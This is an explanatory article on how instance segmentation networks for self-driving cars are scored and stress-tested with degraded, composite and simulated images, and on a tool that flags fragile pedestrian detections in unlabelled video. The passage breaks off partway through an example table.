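# Testing instance segmentation for driving with altered, rendered and simulated images

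## Instance segmentation and how a test scores it

Instance segmentation finds every object of chosen classes in an image and gives each one its own label and mask, the set of pixels that the object covers. In driving, it picks out individual road users, such as cars, pedestrians and cyclists, in a camera image. The neural networks that do this sometimes miss people, report people who are not there, or merge neighbouring people into one. To find such mistakes before they matter on a road, engineers test the networks on images whose content they already know. These include ordinary photographs, photographs that engineers have deliberately degraded or pasted objects into, and images made entirely by computer.

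### What each task outputs

In a photograph from a car's front camera, two pedestrians stand shoulder to shoulder at a crossing, and a parked car hides part of another car behind it. The rest of the image is road, buildings and sky.

Object detection returns four rectangular boxes for this scene, each with a class. A box around a pedestrian includes some of the road behind her, and the two pedestrians' boxes overlap. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road, building, sky, car or person. The two pedestrians then form one connected patch of "person", and the output doesn't show that it contains two people. Instance segmentation returns four masks. *Redefining Instance Matching* (2026) describes a format in which each mask usually comes with a class label and a confidence score.

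Instance segmentation covers only countable objects, so road and sky get no mask. In *Panoptic Segmentation*, Kirillov, He and colleagues (2018) proposed a task that gives every pixel both a class and an object number. Panoptic masks cannot overlap because each pixel has only one number, whereas instance segmentation allows a network to output two overlapping masks for the same pedestrian. A scoring rule has to deal with such duplicates.

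### Mask R-CNN, step by step

*Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) introduced the historical reference design. It extends an existing object detector, Faster R-CNN, with a part that outputs masks. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still presents the design as a dominant approach.

The process starts with a backbone, a convolutional network that converts the whole image into feature maps. These are coarse grids in which each cell holds a list of numbers summarising one patch of the image. The better versions use a feature pyramid, which supplies grids at several scales, so that the model can use a finer grid for a distant pedestrian and a coarser one for a nearby lorry.

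A region proposal network then picks out boxes that may contain an object, up to 1,000 per image in the pyramid version. For each box, the network cuts the matching piece out of the feature map. Faster R-CNN rounded the box's coordinates to whole grid cells. With one cell for every 16 pixels, rounding can shift an edge by up to 8 pixels, which hardly affects whether the network recognises a car but spoils its outline. He and colleagues replaced the rounding with RoIAlign, which keeps the exact coordinates and interpolates between neighbouring cells. In their comparison, this change raised average precision (AP, a score from 0 to 100 defined below) from 26.9 to 30.3.

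One branch predicts the class from the cut-out features, a second corrects the box and a third predicts the mask. When the network runs on new images, the class and box branches run first. Non-maximum suppression then discards any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one too heavily, and the mask branch runs only on the 100 highest-scoring boxes that remain. The mask branch outputs a small grid of values, which the network stretches to the size of the box and thresholds at 0.5 to separate object from background. The branch predicts a separate mask for every class, and the class branch's prediction determines which one is used. When He and colleagues made the classes compete for each pixel instead, AP fell from 30.3 to 24.8.

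Each stage can fail on a pedestrian in a different way. If no proposal covers the pedestrian, no later stage can detect them. If two people stand close together, the filter can delete one person's box as a duplicate of the other's. Even when the box is correct, the mask may spill onto a neighbouring person. He and colleagues call overlap between objects of the same class a core difficulty of the task. Such overlap is common in street scenes. Images in Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs from German cities, contain six people and nine cars on average.

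*Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation* (Cheng, Misra and colleagues, 2021) introduced Mask2Former, which predicts masks without first detecting boxes. The model starts from a fixed set of learned vectors ("object queries", 100 by default), and each query yields one mask and one class. A transformer refines the queries layer by layer, and in each layer a query uses image features only from inside the mask it predicted previously. The best version reached 50.1 AP on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, where Mask R-CNN had reached 37.1 in its main 2017 results. Promptable models let the user choose the classes with a prompt. With Meta's SAM 3, described in *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), the user types a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and the model masks every matching object, often without any retraining. SAM 3 estimates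 whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image and multiplies every candidate's score by that estimate, so one low estimate can reduce the confidence of all the pedestrians in a picture.

Researchers still train models for a single job, even with the newer designs available. *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025) compares SAM 3 as released with fine-tuned YOLO models, which are fast enough for real-time use. *Large-scale EM Benchmark for Multi-Organelle Instance Segmentation in the Wild* (2026), a study of microscope images, includes both Mask2Former and an earlier SAM among its baselines. Speed matters in a car, and SAM 3 needs 30 milliseconds per image even on an H200, a data-centre processor.

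### Counting hits and misses

A test compares the output with ground truth, the labels that it treats as correct. For photographs, people usually draw the masks or correct masks that a model has proposed. For rendered images, the rendering software can supply them. The basic measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU). For a predicted mask p and a true mask g,

IoU(p, g) = |p ∩ g| / |p ∪ g|

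that is, the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Identical masks have an IoU of 1 and separate masks an IoU of 0. Object detection uses the same formula with boxes.

The tester sets an IoU threshold, often 0.5. A prediction is a true positive (TP) if it has the same class as a real object, its IoU with that object reaches the threshold, and no other prediction has already been matched to the object. An unmatched real object is a false negative (FN), or miss. An unmatched prediction is a false positive (FP), such as a mask on empty road or a second mask on a pedestrian who already has one. A mask on a real pedestrian that is drawn too badly to reach the threshold counts as two errors, a false positive for the mask and a false negative for the pedestrian.

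A second threshold concerns confidence. A driving system acts only on predictions whose confidence exceeds a set value. Raising the value removes false positives and tends to add false negatives. Two ratios describe the balance at any one setting:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the network reports.

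AP condenses both ratios over all confidence settings into one number. The common version comes from COCO, and Hugging Face hosts a lightly changed copy of the official scoring code, from which the procedure is plain. Within each image, the code goes through the predictions of one class from the most to the least confident and pairs each with the free object that it overlaps most. It then ranks the predictions from all images in one list, moves down the list and computes precision and recall after each entry. At 101 levels of recall (0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1) it takes the best precision available at that recall or higher, or zero if the network never gets so far. It does all this for ten IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. For one class,

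AP = 100 × (1/10) Σₜ (1/101) Σᵣ Pₜ(r)

where Pₜ(r) is the precision at IoU threshold t and recall level r. The headline figure is the mean over classes. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, documents the same default thresholds. The strict ones weigh heavily: the best Mask R-CNN on Cityscapes scored 58.1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 alone, and 32.0 over all ten.

Carion and colleagues object that AP does not measure calibration, which is how closely a prediction's confidence matches its chance of being correct. AP uses confidence values only to rank predictions. A network that gave every pedestrian a confidence of 0.2 and every false alarm 0.1 could score a perfect 100, yet a car that discarded predictions below 0.5 would detect no pedestrians. Carion and colleagues therefore score only predictions above 0.5 in their own benchmark.

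### Two pedestrians in one mask

Suppose each of the two pedestrians at the crossing covers 1,000 pixels, and the network merges them into one mask covering the same 2,000 pixels. The mask's overlap with either pedestrian is 1,000 pixels and the union is 2,000, so the IoU with each is 0.5. Under the COCO rules, an IoU equal to the threshold is enough for a match, but one mask can match only one object.

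| IoU threshold | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 to 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, one pedestrian counts as found and the other as missed. Which one counts as found depends only on their order in the list of labels. At every higher threshold, both are missed. If this were the whole test, AP would be about 5 out of 100, because precision is perfect at half of the recall levels for one of the ten thresholds and zero everywhere else. The same output would get a perfect score for semantic segmentation, because every pixel has the right class.

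The result also depends on conventions unrelated to the network. Kirillov and colleagues require an IoU strictly above 0.5, which guarantees that no mask can match two objects in a panoptic output. Under their rule, the merged mask matches neither pedestrian even at the lowest threshold. Annotators sometimes draw one group label around adjacent people who are hard to separate. If they had done so here, the rule would have excluded the merged mask from the count, and the test would have recorded no false positive and no missed pedestrian.

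### What one average can hide

Mask R-CNN's average of 32.0 on Cityscapes combines scores for several classes, including 49.1 for cars, 34.8 for pedestrians and 18.7 for bicycles. Scores by class don't show differences within a class. For example, children, road workers and people in wheelchairs all belong to the class "person".

If a test set has 1,000 pedestrians, 20 of them in wheelchairs, and a network finds the other 980 flawlessly but misses all 20, recall stops at 0.98. Precision is then zero at two of the 101 recall levels, and AP for the class is still 98. Averaged over the eight classes of Cityscapes, the loss is a quarter of a point. A network that missed 20 pedestrians at random would get the same score, although its errors would not be concentrated in one group. AP also doesn't measure how long a person goes undetected. Missing thirty people for one frame each lowers it as much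 as missing one person for thirty consecutive frames, roughly a second of video, although the second case is far more dangerous to that person.

The same dilution appears in real measurements. In *UrbanCAD*, Lu, Cai and colleagues (2024) inserted rendered cars into street scenes and opened their doors. For one version of Mask2Former, the IoU on the altered car fell from 96.47 to 83.46 (on a scale of 100), while the IoU over all vehicles fell only from 88.89 to 87.15. The network still found the car, but a tester who looked only at the overall figure would hardly have noticed the effect of opening the doors.

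### Triggering conditions and the simulation gap

Safety engineers use the term "triggering condition" for a feature of the scene that exposes a weakness in the network. An open car door, glare, or a pole right beside a pedestrian could each be one. To establish that the pole matters, a tester would ideally compare two pictures of the same pedestrian in the same light, one with the pole and one without. Such pairs are rare in recorded traffic, but testers can create them with artificial images because they control what changes.

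Rendered images introduce a simulation gap, which is the difference between a network's behaviour on rendered images and on real images of the same content. Real images that match exactly are hard to obtain. Lu and colleagues, who use the term "domain gap", acknowledge that they could not obtain them, and instead compared their artificial images with 100 real frames containing similar vehicles in similar positions. One Mask2Former version reached an IoU of 73.0 on the real frames and between 76.4 and 76.9 on the artificial ones. Because the scenes differed, the higher scores do not show that artificial images are easier for the network.

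### Four kinds of test image

Test images differ in how much of them is artificial. The least artificial is the *degraded photograph*, a real picture whose signal has been altered. Altındiş, Dalva and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Instance Segmentation Models*, applied blur, sensor noise, digital changes such as JPEG compression, and imitation weather such as fog and frost. In one of their street photographs, blur made the network miss the traffic lights and most of the people. Impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, made it classify a pole as a tie. Degradation doesn't move the objects, so the original labels still apply and a tester can measure the fall in AP directly. Very slight degradation is useful even without labels, because it shows which detections are weak enough to vanish. The method cannot add new objects, such as a pedestrian, to a scene.

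A *composite image* is a real photograph into which the tester has placed a cut-out or rendered object. Lu and colleagues fit a 3D car model to a car in a photograph, estimate the light in the street from fisheye cameras, render the model under that light and blend it into the picture with a shadow. The tester knows the new object's position and outline exactly but has to guess its lighting, its shadow and how its edges blend into the photograph, and a network may react to those guesses.

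In a *reconstructed scene*, a renderer produces the whole image using recordings of a real place. 3D Gaussian splatting, one current method, represents a street as a cloud of soft coloured blobs fitted to camera images, and can then show the street from positions where no camera stood. Image quality tends to drop far from the recorded viewpoints, and most such methods allow only limited editing. Reconstructed scenes overlap with composites, since Lu and colleagues also place their cars in reconstructed backgrounds.

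A *fully simulated scene* is generated without a recording of a real street. CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine, assembles its traffic from handmade 3D models. The tester can set every position in advance and gets exact masks for every object. This is the most controllable kind of test image, but Lu and colleagues judge that it has a significant domain gap. When a model misses a pedestrian in CARLA, the cause may be her pose or the way the engine shades her coat.

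## Testing on degraded camera images

A tester makes a degraded test image by altering the pixels of a labelled photograph with a short program. The resulting fall in AP is a better guide to performance on the road when the alteration closely resembles what weather, lenses and sensors do to a real picture.

### Noise and blur

Most degradations are simple arithmetic on pixel brightness, which runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Altındiş and colleagues list the settings they used for medium strength, level 3 of 5. To imitate a sensor in poor light, their code adds a random number to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.18. A mid-grey pixel of 0.5 then ends up between 0.32 and 0.68 about two-thirds of the time. Light reaches a sensor in discrete particles, so the amount each pixel collects fluctuates, which is called shot noise. To imitate this, the code multiplies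 the brightness by 12, draws a random whole number with that average and divides it by 12. Impulse noise, which imitates a defective sensor, overwrites about 9% of the pixels.

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The table of weights, called a kernel, determines the kind of blur. A bell-shaped kernel softens the picture, a disc imitates an out-of-focus lens, and a line imitates camera movement during the exposure. To lower contrast, the code subtracts the picture's mean brightness, multiplies the result by 0.2 and adds the mean back.

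These operations leave objects in place, but the elastic transform, another common distortion, moves pixels by random offsets. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that the labels do not move with the pixels, so part of the measured loss comes from a mismatch between image and labels.

### Haze and defocus depend on distance

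In haze, light from an object fades on its way to the camera, while the haze scatters daylight into the lens. Both effects grow with distance. The standard model gives the colour I of each pixel x as

I(x) = J(x) · exp(−β d(x)) + A · (1 − exp(−β d(x)))

where J is the colour in clear air, A is the colour of the hazy air, d is the distance in metres to whatever the pixel shows, and β sets the thickness of the haze. With β at 0.02 per metre, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 82% of her own colour. At 50 metres she keeps 37%, and at 100 metres 14%. The contrast between her coat and a wall just behind her shrinks by the same factor.

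A program without distance data must apply one percentage to the whole image. Applying 37% hides the pedestrian at 10 metres far too much and leaves the one at 100 metres nearly three times as clear as it should be.

Defocus has a similar problem. A lens is sharp at one distance only, and a point at any other distance spreads into a disc on the sensor. For a simple lens with aperture diameter D and focal length f, focused at distance s, a point at distance d makes a disc of diameter

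c = D · f / (s − f) · |d − s| / d

Within one picture, only the last factor varies. If the lens focuses at 10 metres, that factor is 0 for a pedestrian at 10 metres, 1 for one at 5 metres and 0.5 for one at 20 metres. A uniform blur would soften all three pedestrians equally. When the car is moving, motion blur also varies with distance, because a nearby kerb streaks across the image while distant buildings barely shift.

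With real lenses, the centre and edges of the picture are rarely equally sharp, and mass production makes every lens slightly different. Brummel (2021), in *Performance evaluation of state-of-the-art Computer Vision Systems*, simulated such a lens at up to seven focus settings. The test images came from Cityscapes and from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving videos. Brummel tested two extensions of Mask R-CNN, Hybrid Task Cascade on pedestrians and Cascade Mask R-CNN on cars, and computed recall separately for each position in the image. The losses in recall correlated with the places where the simulated lens was least sharp. A single recall figure for the whole image can hide such a loss, for instance near the edge, where a pedestrian may be stepping off the kerb.

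### Losing a person in light haze

In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018) tested several of the leading person detectors of the time on degraded images. Besides the usual uniform degradations, they applied haze and defocus that varied with distance. A single photograph doesn't record distance, so they computed these two effects using pairs of images from side-by-side cameras, in which near objects shift more between the two views than far ones. In some cases, performance collapsed after changes that a human viewer could barely perceive.

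Their most striking results are for MS-CNN, a convolutional detector, under moderate blur and haze. Suppose the detector reports a woman with a confidence of 0.9 in the original image and 0.2 in the hazy one. To keep detecting her, an engineer would have to lower the confidence threshold to 0.2, and the detector would then also report many people who are not there. Pezzementi and colleagues counted these false positives per image at each threshold. In the examples they picked out, keeping the person detected raised the false-positive rate by a factor of between 1,000 and 100,000.

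If the original threshold gave one false alarm in 10,000 images, the new one would give between one in ten images and ten per image. At 30 images a second, the original threshold would give a false alarm every five and a half minutes, and the new one would give between three and 300 every second. No car could drive on such output, so in practice the engineer would keep the original threshold and the detector would miss the woman.

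Pezzementi and colleagues chose these images because they showed the largest changes, so the factors describe the worst cases and not a typical pedestrian. These cases matter for safety, and they occurred without an attacker designing them. The researchers also found that a detector's response to the simple, uniform degradations could in some cases predict its response to the degradations computed with distances. This is useful because much recorded footage comes from a single camera, which doesn't measure distance directly.

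### A score for robustness to corruption

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, turned this kind of test into a standard score. They took 15 corruptions from an earlier benchmark for image classification, in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital changes), and applied each at five severity levels. Every test set thus has 75 corrupted copies. The mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the average over all of them:

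mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

where P(c, s) is the network's AP on the copy with corruption c at severity s. The relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides this mean by the score on clean images:

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

A network with a clean AP of 40 and a mean AP of 24 under corruption has an rPC of 60%. It might have scored 24 under all 15 corruptions, or 40 under nine of them and zero under the other six, possibly including snow. Only the separate scores for each corruption show which happened.

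Michaelis and colleagues asked developers not to train on any of the 15 corruptions. Earlier experiments with classifiers had found that training on one corruption did not help with others, so a network trained on the test corruptions would score highly but might still fail on unfamiliar ones.

Street scenes gave the worst results. Faster R-CNN, the box detector on which Mask R-CNN builds, kept 60.4% of its clean score on Pascal VOC, a collection of fairly simple photographs, and 50.2% on COCO. It kept only 33.4% on Cityscapes, which contains many small objects. For instance segmentation on Cityscapes, Mask R-CNN fell from a mask AP of 32.7 on clean images to a mean of 10.0 on degraded ones, an rPC of 30.5%.

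Michaelis and colleagues then repainted the training images with the textures of randomly chosen paintings, which left the labels unchanged and made texture a less reliable clue to an object's class. The mask scores on Cityscapes were:

| Training images for Mask R-CNN | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.7 | 10.0 | 30.5% |
| Repainted only | 23.0 | 11.3 | 49.2% |
| Both | 32.1 | 14.9 | 46.3% |

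Training on both original and repainted images worked best and barely lowered the score on clean images. The network trained only on repainted images has a higher rPC, but only because rPC is measured relative to the clean score, which is poor for that network. Michaelis and colleagues therefore rank networks by mPC and use rPC as additional information.

The number of pixels a corruption changes, or how much it changes them, poorly predicts the harm it does. Fog and brightness changes alter the whole image but leave local structure intact, and they lower detectors' scores comparatively little. Impulse noise lowers scores drastically even though it changes few pixels.

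The severity levels are not a common scale either. Becker and colleagues measured how far each level of the usual corruptions departs from the clean COCO image. The strongest JPEG compression distorts an image less than the weakest Gaussian noise by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares images pixel by pixel, but more by a learned measure of visible difference. For colour saturation, level 3 is milder than level 2 on every measure they used. Operations called "Gaussian blur" can also differ quite a lot in strength between programs. An mPC of 24 is therefore comparable with another network's score only if the same program made the images for both, and it doesn't correspond to any particular amount of bad weather.

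### Network designs that hold up better

In the tests by Michaelis and colleagues, using a larger backbone raised Faster R-CNN's rPC on COCO from 50.2% to 56.6%, while more elaborate components after the backbone left rPC at about 50%. Later components can do little if noise has already ruined the features that the backbone extracts.

Altındiş and colleagues made the comparison specifically for instance segmentation. They tested models trained on clean COCO images and averaged AP over 15 corruptions at severity 3 only, so their means are not directly comparable with mPC. They also ran the same models on clean images from Cityscapes and BDD100K, where the cameras, streets and object sizes differ from those in COCO, and found that different designs did better in each test.

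Normalisation is the step in which a network rescales its internal values to a standard mean and spread. Batch normalisation learns the mean and spread of these values from batches of training images and reuses them on new images. A synchronised version pools the batches of several processors. Group normalisation computes the mean and spread afresh from each image, so it can adjust to a shift that noise or fog produces across the picture. Two versions of Mask R-CNN, trained from scratch and identical except for this step, scored 39.6 with group normalisation and 39.3 with synchronised batch normalisation on clean COCO images. On corrupted COCO images, they averaged 25.8 and 22.1 respectively. The order reversed on BDD100K, which contains real images of American streets, where group normalisation scored 24.0 and synchronised batch normalisation scored 26.0.

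The other contrast is between models that work in several stages, such as Mask R-CNN, and single-stage models, which predict masks without first proposing boxes and then examining each one:

| Model (ResNet-50 backbone) | Type | Clean COCO | Corrupted COCO | Ratio | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | multi-stage | 37.1 | 20.9 | 56% | 26.9 | 21.8 |
| QueryInst | multi-stage | 41.4 | 25.1 | 61% | 29.5 | 23.8 |
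| SOLOv2 | single-stage | 37.5 | 22.2 | 59% | 23.5 | 18.8 |
| YOLACT++ | single-stage | 33.7 | 24.7 | 73% | 14.9 | 12.8 |

YOLACT++ lost the least performance under corruption but did worst on street scenes. Altındiş and colleagues suggest that its single-stage design may explain the robustness. But SOLOv2 is also single-stage and its ratio is close to Mask R-CNN's, which weakens that explanation. The street scores were poor because the single-stage models could not handle images much larger than those they were trained on. The researchers used street images at full resolution, up to 1024 × 2048 pixels, without retuning the models.

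Their most worrying result for driving comes from combined corruptions. When they applied one corruption from each of the four groups at once, all at the lowest severity, Mask R-CNN's score fell from 37.1 to 8.6, far below its average of 20.9 under a single corruption of medium strength. YOLACT++ scored 16.3. A wet night drive can easily combine sensor noise, motion blur, drops on the lens and compression, so tests with one corruption at a time probably understate the difficulty.

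### Unfamiliar textures

A pedestrian in an unusually patterned dress can be in sharp focus and still look unlike anyone in the training images. Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Trapped in texture bias?*, tested 68 trained models on this kind of change. Like Michaelis and colleagues, they repainted photographs with textures from paintings, but they repainted the test images rather than the training images.

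Their method passes the photograph c and the painting s through an encoder f, which turns each into feature maps. It shifts the photograph's features to match the statistics of the painting's (an operation called AdaIN), mixes the result with the original features and converts the mixture back into an image with a decoder g:

T(c, s, α) = g((1 − α) f(c) + α AdaIN(f(c), f(s)))

At α = 1 the new texture has full strength. Even at α = 0 the image differs slightly from the original, because encoding and decoding distort small details. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore made a control series that blends the original and repainted images pixel by pixel, which preserves the original shapes for longer as α rises. They also used the true masks to restrict the repainting to the objects alone or to the background alone. With the various strengths, this gave 61 versions of the COCO test images, and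 testing 68 models on each version took 4,148 evaluations.

YOLACT++, SOLOv2 and SOTR (a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer) were significantly more robust than the other frameworks. Robustness also improved with deeper backbones and with designs that adapt their filters to the input, while pre-training, longer training and data augmentation made little difference. YOLACT++ performed well under both noise and changed texture, in separate studies.

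Two features of the images limit what can be concluded from the scores about pedestrians in unusual clothes. Repainting only the object leaves a sharp seam exactly along its true outline, and a model could benefit from this edge, which real clothes would not have. Small objects, which include most distant pedestrians in a street scene, also suffered about the same structural damage at every strength, so it is hard to separate the effect of a new texture from the effect of image damage.

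### Results from 2025 and 2026

All the networks in these comparisons date from before 2023, but newer work has not changed the basic finding. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation*, a 2025 review and evaluation, tested models that take class names as text on the same 15 kinds of corruption. Their performance degraded in much the same way, and none was markedly more robust than the rest. Models that classify pixels directly did better than models that first propose regions. The largest recent comparison, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), comprises 6,139 evaluations of 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, but its segmentation models are semantic, so they do not separate one pedestrian from another.

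Becker and colleagues ran YOLOv10, a fast box detector, on 5,000 COCO images with 59 degradations, including 16 that imitate faults in real cameras and their electronics. The simulated camera faults made the detector fail abruptly, an effect that the standard corruptions and the milder distortions from image-quality research did not reproduce well. A network that scores well on the standard corruptions may therefore still be vulnerable to camera faults.

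In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected 38 categories of perturbation from the literature and kept 32, dropping those that change the correct answer, such as rotations that can turn the road upside down. They increased each perturbation until they could no longer make out the scene, took the last intelligible level as the maximum and divided the range into five steps. They then tested SegFormer, a semantic segmentation network, and a system that keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed. Their software can perturb a simulator's camera feed while the car is driving, so that an error in one frame changes the image the camera captures in the next.

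Every category of perturbation exposed failures, both in the networks alone and in the driving system. Failures lower on the intensity scale are more serious than those at the top, where people can barely read the image. Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained the systems on perturbed images and found that this helped them adapt to conditions they had not encountered, including weather.

Promptable models also perform worse on degraded images. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) and SAM 2, the predecessors of SAM 3, draw a mask around whatever a user marks with a point or a box. *Towards Any-Quality Image Segmentation via Generative and Adaptive Latent Space Enhancement* (2026) lists noise, blur and bad weather among the conditions that lower SAM's performance. In *Enhancing Self-Driving Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Ravindran, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that both models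 often fail in bad weather because they don't estimate their own uncertainty. With an added module that does this, SAM did better on driving images in extreme weather. For text prompts, *ROSE-SAM3* (2026) proposes a test that degrades the image while keeping the class names and labels fixed, but it uses aerial and satellite images, which poorly represent the view from a car's front camera.

### Corrupted images and real weather

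Real rain leaves reflections on the road and drops on the windscreen, changes the light, and makes people put up umbrellas. Noise or fog that a program spreads evenly over an image reproduces none of these effects, so a critic can object that the corruption scores measure little more than resistance to image-processing software.

In one test, Michaelis and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes, a version of the street photographs with artificial fog that its makers designed to look as realistic as possible. AP was 36.4 on the clean images and fell to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7 as the fog thickened, with β at 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. Even in the thickest of these fogs, AP was 51% of the clean score, compared with an average of 33% across the 15 corruptions.

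To test the effect of real weather, they trained the detector on BDD100K images tagged as clear and tested it on 725 images each of clear, rainy and snowy weather. AP was 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. The small drop in rain may be partly because many of the "rainy" images show only a wet road. The validation set had only 13 foggy images, too few to use. A detector trained on daytime images had an AP of 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. The scenes also differ between the sets, so the differences in AP reflect the traffic in the images as well as the weather.

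Adding repainted images to the training set improved scores both on artificially corrupted images and on real images taken in snow or at night. It closed 21% of the gap between clean and corrupted scores on Cityscapes, 43% of the gap in the thickest artificial fog, 17% in real snow and 12% at night. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that robustness to synthetic and to natural corruption are connected, and the improvement in every condition supports this. The evidence from real images is thin, though, because the gains in snow and at night are a point of AP or less, and chance could account for some of that.

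ACDC, a later collection of real driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, is a harder test than wet roads. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) uses it to compare semantic segmentation models, including a Mask2Former trained on Cityscapes, on real bad weather and on synthetic corruptions. The study covers a limited number of settings because of the computing required. It doesn't establish how the match between synthetic and real corruptions depends on severity, so testers still have no table matching levels of artificial fog to real fog.

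Promptable models also had much room for improvement on ACDC. *GaRA-SAM* (Lee, Gwon and colleagues, 2025) added small trainable modules to a frozen SAM to adjust its processing to the degradation in each image. This raised IoU by up to 21.3 percentage points over the best earlier method. A gain of that size on real photographs is stronger evidence than gains on artificially degraded images. But SAM is given a point or box that marks the object, so the IoU measures only how well the model outlines an object, such as a pedestrian in fog, after it has been located.

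## Finding weak detections in unlabelled footage

The scores for degraded images all depend on labels, but most of the video that test cars record has none. *Autonomous Safety in Sight* (2020), an article in the simulation company Ansys's magazine, *Ansys Advantage*, reports that a car with five cameras produces more than 24 terabytes of data a day, and that labelling one hour of driving takes about 800 hours. At 30 frames a second, that is about 27 seconds of work per frame. Developers can therefore label only a fraction of their footage, and they need a way to choose which parts to label.

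Hologram, a software tool from Edge Case Research, automates that choice. It runs ordinary recorded video through a perception network twice, once unaltered and once slightly perturbed, and flags the objects whose detection changes between the two passes. Edge Case Research is a Pittsburgh company that grew out of work by Michael Wagner and Phil Koopman at Carnegie Mellon University.

The company conceived Hologram in 2018. In September 2019 it agreed to combine the tool with Ansys's simulation products, as Symonds (2019) reported in *ANSYS and Edge Case Research combine efforts to improve edge case simulations*. Ansys launched its own version, SCADE Vision, that month.

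Hologram uses an effect that Pezzementi and colleagues measured, in which barely visible haze or blur makes a detector lose a person. In a 2019 conference talk, *Edge Cases and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman wrote that the noise shows which detections are brittle but "more importantly" that the tool in practice finds false negatives in unlabelled video. If he is right, a developer can use the perturbed copy of a recording to find people the network misses in the original.

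### Why slight noise can point to a miss

As a simple model, suppose a network reports a pedestrian when its confidence reaches 0.5, and a slight perturbation shifts that confidence up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. A pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.9 then drops below the threshold about once in 30,000 perturbations, while one at 0.55 drops below it 31% of the time. In this model, the detections that vanish are mostly those whose confidence was already close to the threshold.

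Ordinary driving also alters the image. Between frames, the pedestrian takes part of a step, the car moves and the light on her coat changes. A detection that disappears under slight artificial blur may also disappear under these changes, so a weak detection in one frame suggests that the network may miss the same person in another frame or on another day.

The model oversimplifies by assuming that every detection's confidence shifts by a similar amount. If that were true, a tester could skip the second pass and just look for low confidence. But real networks can be confident in fragile detections, and the second pass can expose one whose confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.2.

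### The two passes

The software first runs the raw video through the network and stores every detection. It then alters the frames slightly, for example by blurring or sharpening them. According to Ansys Advantage, a person would still recognise every object in the altered frames. The software runs these frames through the network in a second pass and compares the two sets of detections frame by frame.

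The software must match detections of the same object across the original and altered images before comparing them. Blur and noise leave objects in place, so two boxes around the same pedestrian should overlap almost completely, and a tester could match them by IoU, as when matching predictions to ground truth. Small differences are normal, but the software marks a detection as weak if it disappears or changes markedly.

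SCADE Vision shows the result as a chart of the drive, with one bar per frame. Grey stands for ordinary detections, orange for weak detections and red for suspected false negatives. In the video, the software draws green, orange and red boxes around the objects.

The Ansys article describes Hologram as making only slight changes to the recorded frames, but an undated trade article, Fierce Sensors' *Collaborators Hit The Gas On Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describes it as generating new scenarios by changing the lighting and weather and even moving cars and pedestrians. Moving a pedestrian in a recording is much harder than blurring the frame, because the software must fill in whatever was behind her.

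The published examples use boxes, but the comparison would also work with masks, which would reveal more about instance segmentation. Suppose the network gives two adjacent pedestrians separate masks in the original frame but merges them in the blurred one. The tester can tell from the drop in IoU that the network's separation of the two people is fragile, even though the outer edge of the pair may hardly have moved.

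### Inferring a miss without labels

An orange flag requires only the two sets of detections. A red flag is harder to justify because it means the network missed a real object, and there is no label to confirm that the object exists.

The public descriptions do not specify this rule. Two patent applications are relevant. The earlier, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception System Quality* (European Patent Office, 2021), covers the detection method, but its abstract mentions only two input streams, at least one of them altered, and a comparison of the two detection lists. In the later one, *Automated Identification of Training Data Candidates for Perception Systems* (2023), Doonan, Myers and colleagues refer to the earlier application for the method and do not mention neighbouring frames. The Ansys article explains what the colours mean but gives no rule for choosing between them. In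 MfgRobots' *Unlocking AI Value with Unlabeled Data*, a reworded copy of an EE Times article, Koopman refers to proprietary algorithms.

Two comparisons could help find missed pedestrians in the available data. If the network detects a pedestrian only in the altered frame, it may have missed her in the original. If it detects her in the frames before and after but not in the one between, it probably missed her there, since a person would not disappear for only a thirtieth of a second.

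Ansys Advantage describes analysing footage after the drive, which lets an analyst check the frames before and after a detection. A box that flickers orange for several frames and then stays green shows that the detection was weak when the object came into view. Someone watching only the later frames would see a correct detection and miss the earlier weakness. The article does not make clear whether the software uses later frames to infer misses or only displays the sequence for the analyst to interpret.

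### One pedestrian over ten frames

The numbers in the following example are invented. A pedestrian is visible in all ten frames, which span a third of a second, and the network reports her if its confidence is at least 0.5. The flags follow the two rules inferred above, which may differ from the product's actual rules.

| Frame | Confidence, unaltered | Confidence, perturbed | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
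| 1 | 0.21 | 0.18 | none |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.34 | weak detection |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.41 | weak detection |
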